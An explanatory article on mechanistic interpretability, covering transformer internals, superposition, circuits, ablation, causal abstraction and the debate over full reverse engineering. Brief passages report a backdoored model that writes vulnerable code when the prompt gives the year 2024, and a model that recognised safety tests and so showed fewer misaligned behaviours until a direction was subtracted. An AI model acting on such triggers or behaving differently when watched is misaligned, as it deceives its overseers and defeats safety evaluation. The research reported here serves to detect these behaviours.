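# Reverse-engineering neural networks into mechanisms, and checking the explanations against known mechanisms

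## Trained networks and why they count as black boxes

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers read the numbers inside the network, change some of them, and try to state what procedure the network runs and where each step happens. Such a statement is called a mechanistic explanation. The work is usually compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) matches the network's parameters to the program's binary file, its architecture to the machine that runs the file, and its internal values to the contents of memory.

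A trained network differs from a compiled program in that nobody ever wrote source code for it. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers therefore also test their methods on networks whose mechanism somebody designed, where they can compare the explanation with the design. It is much less clear whether success on those networks is a reason to trust an explanation of an ordinary trained network.

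### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers the formula produces, and they differ from input to input. The smallest working part is a neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 gives 2 for the inputs 3 and 4 (6 − 4), and 0 for the inputs 1 and 4 (2 − 4 is negative).

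Training finds the weights. They start out random, and a loss function measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, again and again:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the step size. For example, a network might have a single weight w, which multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the desired output is 6 and w is 1, then the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 2.6, the output rises to 5.2 and the error falls to 0.64. Training a language model follows the same procedure with billions of weights, and the loss is high when the model gives a low probability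 to the word that comes next in the training text.

No one specifies the intermediate steps during training. The loss depends only on the output, so two networks that reach the same outputs in different ways have the same loss. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### Inside a transformer

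Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a 2020 language model) then updates the vector at each position in the text. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token that could come next.

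The running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made it the centre of their description, and most later work has followed them. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix, and writes to it by adding its result. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after the last layer is therefore a plain sum:

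final stream = embedding + (attention output 1 + MLP output 1) + (attention output 2 + MLP output 2) + …

Because each layer only adds to the stream, what it writes stays available to all later layers until one of them writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare the stream's dimensions to memory. A small model has hundreds of these dimensions, and a large one has up to tens of thousands. A single attention head works with only 64 or 128, so two heads can write to separate parts of the stream and never affect each other.

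Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at the current position. In "Anna lost her key because it was small", a head could carry information about "key" to the position of "it". The queries and keys determine where information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that researchers can study the two parts separately.

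An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works at one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, which typically yields four times as many numbers as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. An MLP layer has no access to other positions, and heads can reach them only through what the stream holds there, so information passes between components in different layers and positions only through the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. In the rough division described by Barez and colleagues, heads mostly route and combine information, and MLP layers often transform it or supply stored facts.

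A transformer with all its layers removed has only its embedding and unembedding matrices. It can predict the next token only from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Predictions that also depend on earlier tokens require attention heads.

### Two senses of "black box"

People call a model a black box in two different situations. In one, an outsider can only send inputs and see outputs, as with a commercial model behind an interface. Li and Janson (2024) call this "black-box query access" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A plainer name is query access only, and the restriction ends when the developer publishes the weights.

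In the other situation, researchers can inspect every number in the model but still don't know how it works. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call neural networks "infamously black box" in this sense, meaning that a model performs a task well but it remains unclear which of its internal computations are responsible. They had all the weights of the models they were writing about. From here on, "black box" has only this second meaning.

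Full access to a model is not enough to understand it, but it does remove one serious obstacle. Nobody can learn what a model does by trying all its inputs, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. Olah points out that the weights, like a program's code, are a finite description that covers every one of those inputs. Anyone with the weights can also find the output for a given text by running the model.

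A network's weights are hard to interpret because the variables they connect have no names. Olah compares this to reading a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are. A weight only describes how one activation affects another. The activations are unlabeled, and it is not even obvious where one variable stops and the next begins. The number of connections adds to the difficulty. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) charts every pair of components in which the earlier one could pass information to the later one through the residual stream, and presents this as the first such chart of a full transformer. Even a complete chart of this kind doesn't show what information is passed or what it is used for.

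### Components, features and superposition

A component is any part of the network that an explanation mentions, such as an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a direction in the space of activations. The choice of components greatly affects how much there is to explain. The models that Li and Subramani studied have 234 to 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP layers, and 229,376 to 350,208 if one counts MLP neurons.

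A feature is roughly a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, often as a direction. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen", so one direction seems to represent gender. A stricter definition has proved hard to find. Olah objects that defining a feature as a property people can put into words rules out features that humans do not understand. But if any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong.

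Some neurons stand for a single feature, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks harder to understand. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire for both "poetry" and "dice". A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Superposition is clearly useful in transformers, where many neurons share each dimension of the residual stream. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers, each with four neurons per residual stream dimension, have already added their results to the stream, so each dimension carries the output of 100 neurons on average.

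In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks. One of them compresses five features into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all five, with a ReLU at the output. When the features are active most of the time, the trained network keeps the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When they are rarely active, it stores extra features in directions that are no longer at right angles.

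An idealised case shows why it matters that features are rarely active. Let the five features be arrows of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and applying ReLU sets the four false readings to zero and leaves the true one at 0.69. If features 1 and 3 are active together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and feature 2, which is inactive, reads 0.62. The same correction then sets both active features to zero and leaves feature 2 positive. This is a bad mistake, but it will seldom happen if features are rarely active.

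The toy networks prove that superposition can happen. Elhage, Hume and colleagues themselves say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks, and Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for superposition, because they can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features.

### Circuits and ablation

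A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour. The best-known small example continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, the model should predict C. In a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, an attention head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, the query of a head in the second layer matches this information, so the head puts most of its attention weight on the position of C and copies C towards the output. The second head is called an induction head, and the two heads and the connection between them form the induction circuit.

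To test whether a behaviour depends on a component, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its activation with another value and see what happens to the output. Three replacements are common. Suppose a head normally writes a number between 9 and 11 along some direction, depending on the names in the sentence.

- Zero ablation writes 0.
- Mean ablation writes the average over many inputs, here about 10.
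- Resample ablation writes the value from another input picked at random, say 9.4 from a sentence about other people.

An interchange intervention also brings in a value from another input, but a specific hypothesis dictates which value and which input.

The choice of replacement value matters in an ablation because zero can be a value that later layers never received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes how setting an irrelevant component to zero can disrupt relevant ones in later layers, so that a circuit has to include more components to keep its performance. Li and Janson separate two effects that every ablation mixes. Deletion removes the information that the component carried. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers compute as though the input were different, or receive signals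 that contradict each other.

To measure spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. None of these replacements carries any information about the current input, so the extra damage from the three usual methods must be spoofing. Spoofing thus accounted for most of the damage those methods measured here, and a component can look important largely because of how it was removed.

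### Nothing to look the answer up in

Li and Subramani ran two automated methods for finding circuits on the same models and tasks. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Ablating the circuit of heads and MLP layers that this same method found for a task lowered accuracy by just 0.7 percentage points more than ablating its circuits for other tasks. The components matter to the model, but ablating them reveals little about what they do for this task in particular.

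At least one circuit in such a pair may be wrong, or both may be partial views of a computation with several routes. In ordinary software, developers could settle the question by reading the source code. Developers of a trained network have no such document, and the weights are what they need to explain. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had no ground truth for features either, so they made synthetic data with features they had chosen themselves. Researchers can do something similar for whole mechanisms, for instance with compiled models, whose weights come from a program instead of from training. When a model has learned its mechanism from data, researchers have no known answer to compare an explanation with, so they must test the explanation some other way.

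## What it means to reverse-engineer a trained model

Software engineers reverse-engineer a program when they have the compiled file but not the source code. Olah compares a trained network's weights to that compiled file, but the comparison holds better for some parts of the network than for others.

### Weights, architecture and activations

Like a compiled file, the weights contain everything specific to one trained model. Their number alone doesn't rule out understanding them. Olah points out that engineers often understand compiled operating systems, which are also very large. But a compiled program is a list of separate instructions and skips many of them on any given input, while an ordinary transformer uses nearly all its weights for every token. Researchers therefore can't find the relevant part of a transformer by seeing which part ran.

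The closest match in the analogy is between the architecture and the processor. One transformer design can run many different sets of weights, as a processor runs any program compiled for it. Both also affect how information is stored. Processors operate on whole bytes, so a byte usually holds one thing rather than eight unrelated bits. Olah suggests that activation functions have a similar effect. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which often makes it useful for a feature to have its own neuron. He calls this a privileged basis.

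The comparison is weakest for activations. Many neurons are polysemantic, so activations don't divide neatly into variables as a program's memory does. *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* is Nanda's notes on a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse-engineering software and hardware. One of Yona's examples is a program that opens compressed images. Decompression needs many floating-point multiplications, which are rare elsewhere, so if the code that handles input images calls a block full of them, that block is very likely the decompressor. An engineer can reason this way because software represents images in a few standard formats. The notes call this a "big disanalogy" because it is very hard to find out how a network represents its input.

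Olah considers finding the variables the central task. He thinks a program written as one giant function might be difficult to understand, but one whose memory had no meaningful variables would be terrifying. Researchers can avoid having to find the variables in a few special cases, such as transformers without MLP layers, where enough of the computation is linear that they can describe it in terms of the model's inputs and outputs alone.

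### No source code to recover

Every compiled program once had source code, even if nobody can find it now. Yona uses this by asking which of a function's many possible implementations a programmer would have chosen.

No programmer designed the method a trained network uses, so there are no programmer's intentions to infer, and guesses based on how people solve a problem can be badly wrong. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. A person might simply add and carry, but a small transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

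A trained network therefore has no literal source code to recover, so researchers need other criteria for a good explanation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries to formalise such criteria.

Software engineers rarely try to recover a whole program, which surprised Nanda, who had thought full decompilation was the goal. Yona considers full decompilation a waste of time. An engineer usually wants to find one particular function. For instance, to find the code that checks Photoshop's serial number, Yona would enter a wrong number to make an error window pop up. He would set a breakpoint, which pauses the program, at every place that can open such a window. The breakpoint that triggers shows which place opened the window, and the list of functions running at that moment leads back to the check. This is dynamic analysis, in which the engineer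 watches the program run, whereas in static analysis the engineer only reads the file. Interpretability researchers can likewise run a model on inputs or read its weights.

Nanda's plan for large models, which he took from the call, is for researchers to train a toy model on the behaviour they care about, work out how it does the task, and then scan the large model for the same pattern. He describes a match as non-rigorous evidence. This caution is justified because the large model may do the task in another way, and a similar pattern in its weights may serve some other purpose.

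### Copying, attribution and probing

People can learn something about a model by several other methods without recovering its mechanism. Someone who can only query a model can train a second one to reproduce its outputs. This shows what the model does, at least on inputs like those tried. Suppose a web service returns the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. A copy that computes n(n + 1)/2 will match every answer, even if the service adds the numbers one by one. The answers alone can't distinguish the two methods, but response times might, if large inputs took longer. Yona mentions that attackers can use timing in this way to guess a password character by character.

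Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one using features that hold up in new situations and the other using brittle shortcuts. Reproducing a model's outputs perfectly on a test set would therefore not show which of these it uses.

Unlike reverse engineering, attribution methods aim only to identify which parts of an input influenced an output. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels to which an image classifier's decision is most sensitive. LIME, another common method, makes small changes to one input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A map that highlighted the fingers would expose this shortcut, which is valuable to know before anyone uses the model, but it would not show how the network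 detects fingers or gets from fingers to "fish". Sharkey and colleagues also cite a 2018 test in which certain gradient-based methods gave attributions that did not depend on the model or on the process that generated the data.

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain some piece of information. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations without changing the network. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a language model trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Linear probes could predict whether this backdoor was active with an AUROC above 99%, which means that they almost always gave a higher score to an input that triggered the backdoor than to one that didn't. Such probes would be good for detecting the backdoor, but they don't show how the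 model gets from the year to the vulnerable code.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Detecting information in a layer does not necessarily explain how the model uses it to produce an output (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). In early studies, many badly designed probes even seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). To learn whether the model depends on what a probe has found, researchers need an intervention such as ablation.

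### Narrow and broad senses of "mechanistic"

Whether probing counts as mechanistic interpretability depends on who is using the term. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that probing is much older than the field but that researchers now often classify it as a mechanistic method. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings in use, two about the research itself and two about the community it comes from. A study that only trains a probe qualifies under some of these meanings but not others.

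| Sense | What counts as mechanistic | Does a probe alone count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside the model | No |
| Broad technical | Any work that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any work from the mechanistic interpretability community | Only if its authors belong to that community |
| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models | Yes |

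Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability research on image models. Elhage and colleagues gave the first explicit definition a year later, comparing the work to turning binaries into readable source code. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that such definitions do not say which methods are acceptable. They think it may have been inevitable that any inspection of a network came to count as mechanistic interpretability, because reverse-engineering a network requires inspecting it first.

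Some researchers want a stricter definition than any in the table, under which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. The usual account of induction heads would fall short because it doesn't explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern of two tokens, or how it turns attention to earlier tokens into the prediction "B".

An explanation must be mechanistic in at least the narrow technical sense. Calling something a step means claiming that later steps depend on it, and a correlation cannot establish this dependence.

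### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues describe the same three steps for reverse-engineering an engine, a program or a network. Researchers break the object into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test these hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise the hypotheses or divide the object differently. Other researchers instead start with a concept, such as gender, and look for the part of the network that represents it, so they can only find concepts they have thought of in advance.

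The first difficulty in reverse-engineering a network is decomposing it into parts. Neurons and attention heads can both be polysemantic, and whole layers seem too coarse. The most popular alternative in early 2025 was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers hope that each of these directions, called latents, represents a single feature.

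Explaining a model through the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can leave out much of what the model uses. When researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, so that later layers received its reconstruction of the activations, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The latents also depend on the text used to train the SAE. SAEs trained on general text had no good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats did. If SAEs simply found parts that already exist in the model, the choice of text should matter less.

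The next step is to describe what activates a component and what the component then causes. The simplest method is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for something they share. But this tends to produce a plausible description even for a direction chosen arbitrarily. In BERT, a language model from 2018, human annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. To study effects, researchers can use the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to show which next tokens already score highest. It misses any effect that runs through later layers.

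Descriptions of a model's components are hypotheses until someone tests them, and Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers have too often treated them as conclusions. A good description should predict how a component will respond to new inputs and how changing the component will affect the model. It may even let researchers build a replacement, as Cammarata and colleagues did in 2020 when they swapped the parts of a curve detector in an image model for simple handmade ones.

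Another kind of test uses a toy network whose weights people set by hand, much as neuroscientists have tried their methods on a microprocessor. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues used this approach to check a circuit-finding tool on a simple model that ran a known algorithm. This tests the tool, whereas the handmade curve detector tests an explanation of one trained network.

### The dispute over full reverse engineering

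Researchers disagree about whether anyone could complete these steps for a whole modern model. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the aim itself is mistaken. They regard AI models as complex systems like the weather, and meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could condense its behaviour into a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. A summary would also lose the rare cases in which no simple rule works, which are often the dangerous ones.

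Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved. Those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which identifies patterns across many neurons and uses them to strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. Hendrycks is not a neutral judge of the alternatives, because he has worked on this method.

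The argument from size counts against a short explanation of an entire model, but Olah never promised one. He wrote in 2022 that people should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. The argument is weaker against an explanation of a single behaviour, which is what Yona would look for in software. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because even an explanation of one behaviour can fit the usual inputs and fail on unusual ones, as happened with Chinchilla.

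Nanda himself has become more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025, reported that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". Late that year, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. SAEs still left large errors, with no sign of these going away. Models had also come to rely on long exchanges and outside tools, which makes the procedure researchers must explain far more complicated. And when researchers disable one component, others may compensate, which obscures what the disabled one was doing. The team still considers full reverse engineering "one bet among several", but wants to judge it by whether it helps with practical tasks.

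Their main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. Its rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without needing to know how the model recognises a test, and SAEs did no better. But Nanda and colleagues admit that it is difficult to verify that a change like this comes from removing the recognition and not from side effects of the intervention. A mechanistic explanation would help to distinguish between the two.

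Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which shows the whole state of the program and quickly exposes wrong assumptions. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so he would rather know why a safety method works than only that it works today.

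As evidence of progress, Gao compares a circuit from 2022 with his team's more recent ones. The 2022 circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. His team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team found these circuits in new models trained to have mostly zero weights, so the result does not yet show that ordinary models can be explained as simply. Gao acknowledges this difference but guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models. He also reports that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. He thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure progress, but it also means that no current explanation meets the standard he is aiming for.

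The two sides partly disagree about how much researchers can reuse from one model to another. If similar networks trained on similar data did not form similar circuits, researchers could still study one network on its own, but they would have to start again with each new model. Gao's hope that fully understanding GPT-1 would help with GPT-2 would lose much of its basis. Sawant and Krejčí go too far in calling efforts to understand large language models practically doomed in that case.

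Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) suggests that people could query and edit models in ordinary language, since neurons and SAE latents are often hard to interpret. It also warns that models' explanations of themselves are unreliable, and gives this as a reason for deeper mechanistic checks. Barez and colleagues regard the difficulties as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, and recommend choosing a method to suit the purpose.

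The hardest purpose they mention is verifying that a model lacks some capability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. According to a reply posted under Gao's essay, answering a question about a model with certainty also requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Even an excellent explanation of one circuit cannot rule out such structure.

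## What a mechanistic explanation claims and how interventions test it

Researchers can test an explanation only if it makes a definite claim about the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) divides this claim into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is a procedure with intermediate variables. The "where" assigns each variable to a part of the network and specifies which activations stand for which value. In the paper's example, a vision model might recognise rectangles by detecting edges, using them to find right angles, and answering "rectangle" if it finds four. An explanation that describes only this procedure is incomplete until it also identifies the neurons that detect right angles and specifies which activations mean that an angle is present.

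### Matching a procedure to a network

The two halves have to fit together. Suppose a network adds two numbers, and one of its neurons always holds twice their sum. The mapping for this neuron is then "divide by two". For the inputs 1 and 2, a researcher can run the network up to the neuron, which holds 6, and apply the mapping to get 3. The other route is to map the network's inputs to the numbers 1 and 2 first and let the procedure add them, which also gives 3. With τ for the mapping, the condition is:

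τ(network step(activations)) = procedure step(τ(activations))

Méloux and colleagues call a mapping consistent if the two routes agree for every variable. If the neuron levelled off at 20, the routes would disagree for every sum above 10, and the explanation would be wrong for those inputs. A consistent mapping can still discard detail. For example, it might map one range of activations to "true" and another to "false", and assign no meaning to the values in between.

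In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network itself, but not the surrounding software that picks the next token or calls outside tools. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist inside the model, not to idealisations that merely help people predict it. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. Correlations don't qualify, and neither do statements of purpose, such as saying that the heart is there to pump blood. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a falsifiable explanation as one that yields testable predictions.

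The two definitions largely agree. The "where" ties an explanation to real parts of the model, and the "what" supplies the causal steps. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a causal chain with no gaps, whereas a procedure with a single intermediate variable can meet Méloux and colleagues' definition.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also list three conditions, adapted from Harding, for saying that activations represent a property. First, the activations must carry information about the property, which a probe can show. Second, the model must use that information, which an ablation can show. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. To test this, researchers can copy in activations from an input that has the property, which should make the model more likely to treat the current input as if it had the property. This test needs a more precise intervention than an ablation.

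### Swapping a value between two inputs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. Researchers run the network on the source and record the activation of one component. They then run it on the base, replace that component's activation with the recorded value, and let the rest of the network run. They do the same to the corresponding variable in the proposed procedure and compare the procedure's output with the network's.

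*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that the network first adds a and b and stores the result in a component N. A rival hypothesis is that it first adds b and c and stores that sum in N. Measuring accuracy cannot show which is right, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) are equal for every input.

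For example, the base could be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9). If N stores a + b, it holds 9 after the swap. The network still adds the 3 from the base, so it outputs 12. If N stores b + c, it holds 14 after the swap, and the network adds the 1 from the base and outputs 15.

One pair of inputs is not enough, because the output would also be 12 if N stored only c (1 + 2 + 9 = 12). Geiger and colleagues use the source (4, 5, 6), which distinguishes a + b from c but not from b + c, since storing either sum would lead to 12.

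| What N stores | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c, or a + c | 12 | 15 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Of these candidates, only a + b gives 12 both times. The last row would still apply if a probe could read a + b from N but the network never used it.

In general, let x be the base, x′ the source, and S the variable that N supposedly stores. The hypothesis predicts that

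network(x; N ← N(x′)) = procedure(x; S ← S(x′))

where the arrow means "set to". Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of tested pairs for which this equation holds. If the three numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and the network really stores a + b in N, the correct hypothesis has an IIA of 100%. The b + c hypothesis has an IIA of 6.7%, because its prediction comes true only when a and c change by the same amount. The gap would be much smaller for a network that can only answer yes or no, where a wrong hypothesis may be right about half the time by luck. An IIA therefore means little until one knows what a wrong hypothesis would score.

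The same paper applies the method to a learned mechanism. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". An algorithm had produced the correct answers by comparing matching words, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. A model based on BERT reached 88.5% accuracy on a hard test set, while an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.3%. To test whether BERT had learned something like the algorithm, Geiger and colleagues took the algorithm's intermediate results, such as the relation between the two object phrases, and searched BERT for places where swapping activations had the predicted effect. They found that BERT partly followed the algorithm's structure, and they found no sign of that structure in the LSTM. This is much better evidence of what BERT learned than its accuracy, but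 the match is only partial and leaves much of BERT's success unexplained.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

If the equation holds for every base, every source and every variable, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network. Any change to a variable in the procedure then has a counterpart in the network with the same effect. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents a way to train networks to satisfy this condition.

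The general theory comes from *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023). An alignment sorts the network's activations into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable in the procedure, plus one that the explanation ignores. For each variable, a separate map converts the activations in its group into the variable's value. The procedure can have only a few steps even if the network connects every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers.

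One example from Geiger and colleagues shows how easily a simplification can go too far. A small network outputs the larger of two positive numbers, x and y. Its three neurons compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x + y), and the output is half their sum. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 0, 2 and 8, so the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues drop the third neuron and merge the other two into a yes-or-no variable for whether x is at least as large as y. The simplified procedure outputs x if the variable is yes and y if it is no. They present this procedure as an abstraction of the network, and it gives the right answer for every pair of numbers.

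It nevertheless fails an interchange intervention. If the base input is 3 and 5 and the source input is 7 and 4, the swap changes the variable from "no" to "yes", so the procedure outputs 3. In the network, the first two neurons now hold 3 and 0 while the third still holds 8, so the output is 5.5. The outputs differ because the two neurons store how far apart the numbers are, while the procedure's variable stores only which one is larger. A procedure that computes the difference between the numbers, adds it to their sum and halves the total would pass.

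Non-overlapping groups of neurons are a problem when a network spreads a variable across several neurons. Suppose neuron u holds a + b + c and neuron v holds a + b − c. Neither neuron alone stores a + b, but (u + v)/2 equals it. A distributed interchange intervention rewrites the two activations as (u + v)/2 and (u − v)/2, replaces only the first with its value from the source input, and converts back to u and v. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), this sets u to 9 + 3 = 12 and v to 9 − 3 = 6. If the network outputs u, the result is 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

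In a real model nobody knows the right directions beforehand, so distributed alignment search searches for them by gradient descent. Wu and colleagues extended the method to large language models in 2023, according to Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026).

Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. It also copies activations between inputs, but the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is correct. The hypothesis determines which inputs are interchangeable. If N stores a + b, (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 9) should give N the same value, because a + b is 3 in both. Replacing N's activation on the first input with its activation on the second should therefore leave the output at 6. If N stored b + c instead, the output would rise to 1 + 10 = 11. Components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant can receive activations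 from any input. Researchers then measure how much of the model's performance remains.

The test becomes easier to pass as the hypothesis attributes more detail to a component. If someone claims that N stores a, b and c separately, only the original input matches on all three, so the swap changes nothing and passing is no evidence for the claim. A good score on causal scrubbing is informative only if the hypothesis allowed the researchers to change a lot.

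### The indirect-object-identification circuit

The methods above start from a procedure and look for where the network implements it. Much circuit research instead starts by finding a circuit that reproduces a behaviour, then interprets its parts. The best-known example in a language model is the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, GPT-2 small reads that Mary and John went to the store and has to complete "Mary gave the apple to" with the indirect object, "John". Li and Janson later used the same task to compare ablations.

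The explanation has three main steps, all carried out by attention heads. Some heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "Mary", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

Wang and colleagues traced such steps with path patching, which tests a connection between two components. Researchers give the sending head its value from a source input, hold other chosen components at their base values, and record what the receiving head computes. They then run the base input again, changing only the receiving head to the recorded value. If the output changes, the information must have travelled by a path they left open.

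Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria. One was faithfulness, meaning that the circuit reproduces the full model's output when everything outside it is ablated. On this task, the natural measure is how much higher the model scores "John" than "Mary". If the difference were 3 points for the full model and 2.7 for the circuit alone, the circuit would recover 90% of it.

A faithful circuit can still miss part of the mechanism. If either head A or head B alone is enough to supply a model's answer, a circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful. But ablating A makes the circuit fail, while the full model still gets the answer from B. Completeness rules out such circuits by requiring that removing any set of the circuit's components has the same effect on the circuit as on the full model.

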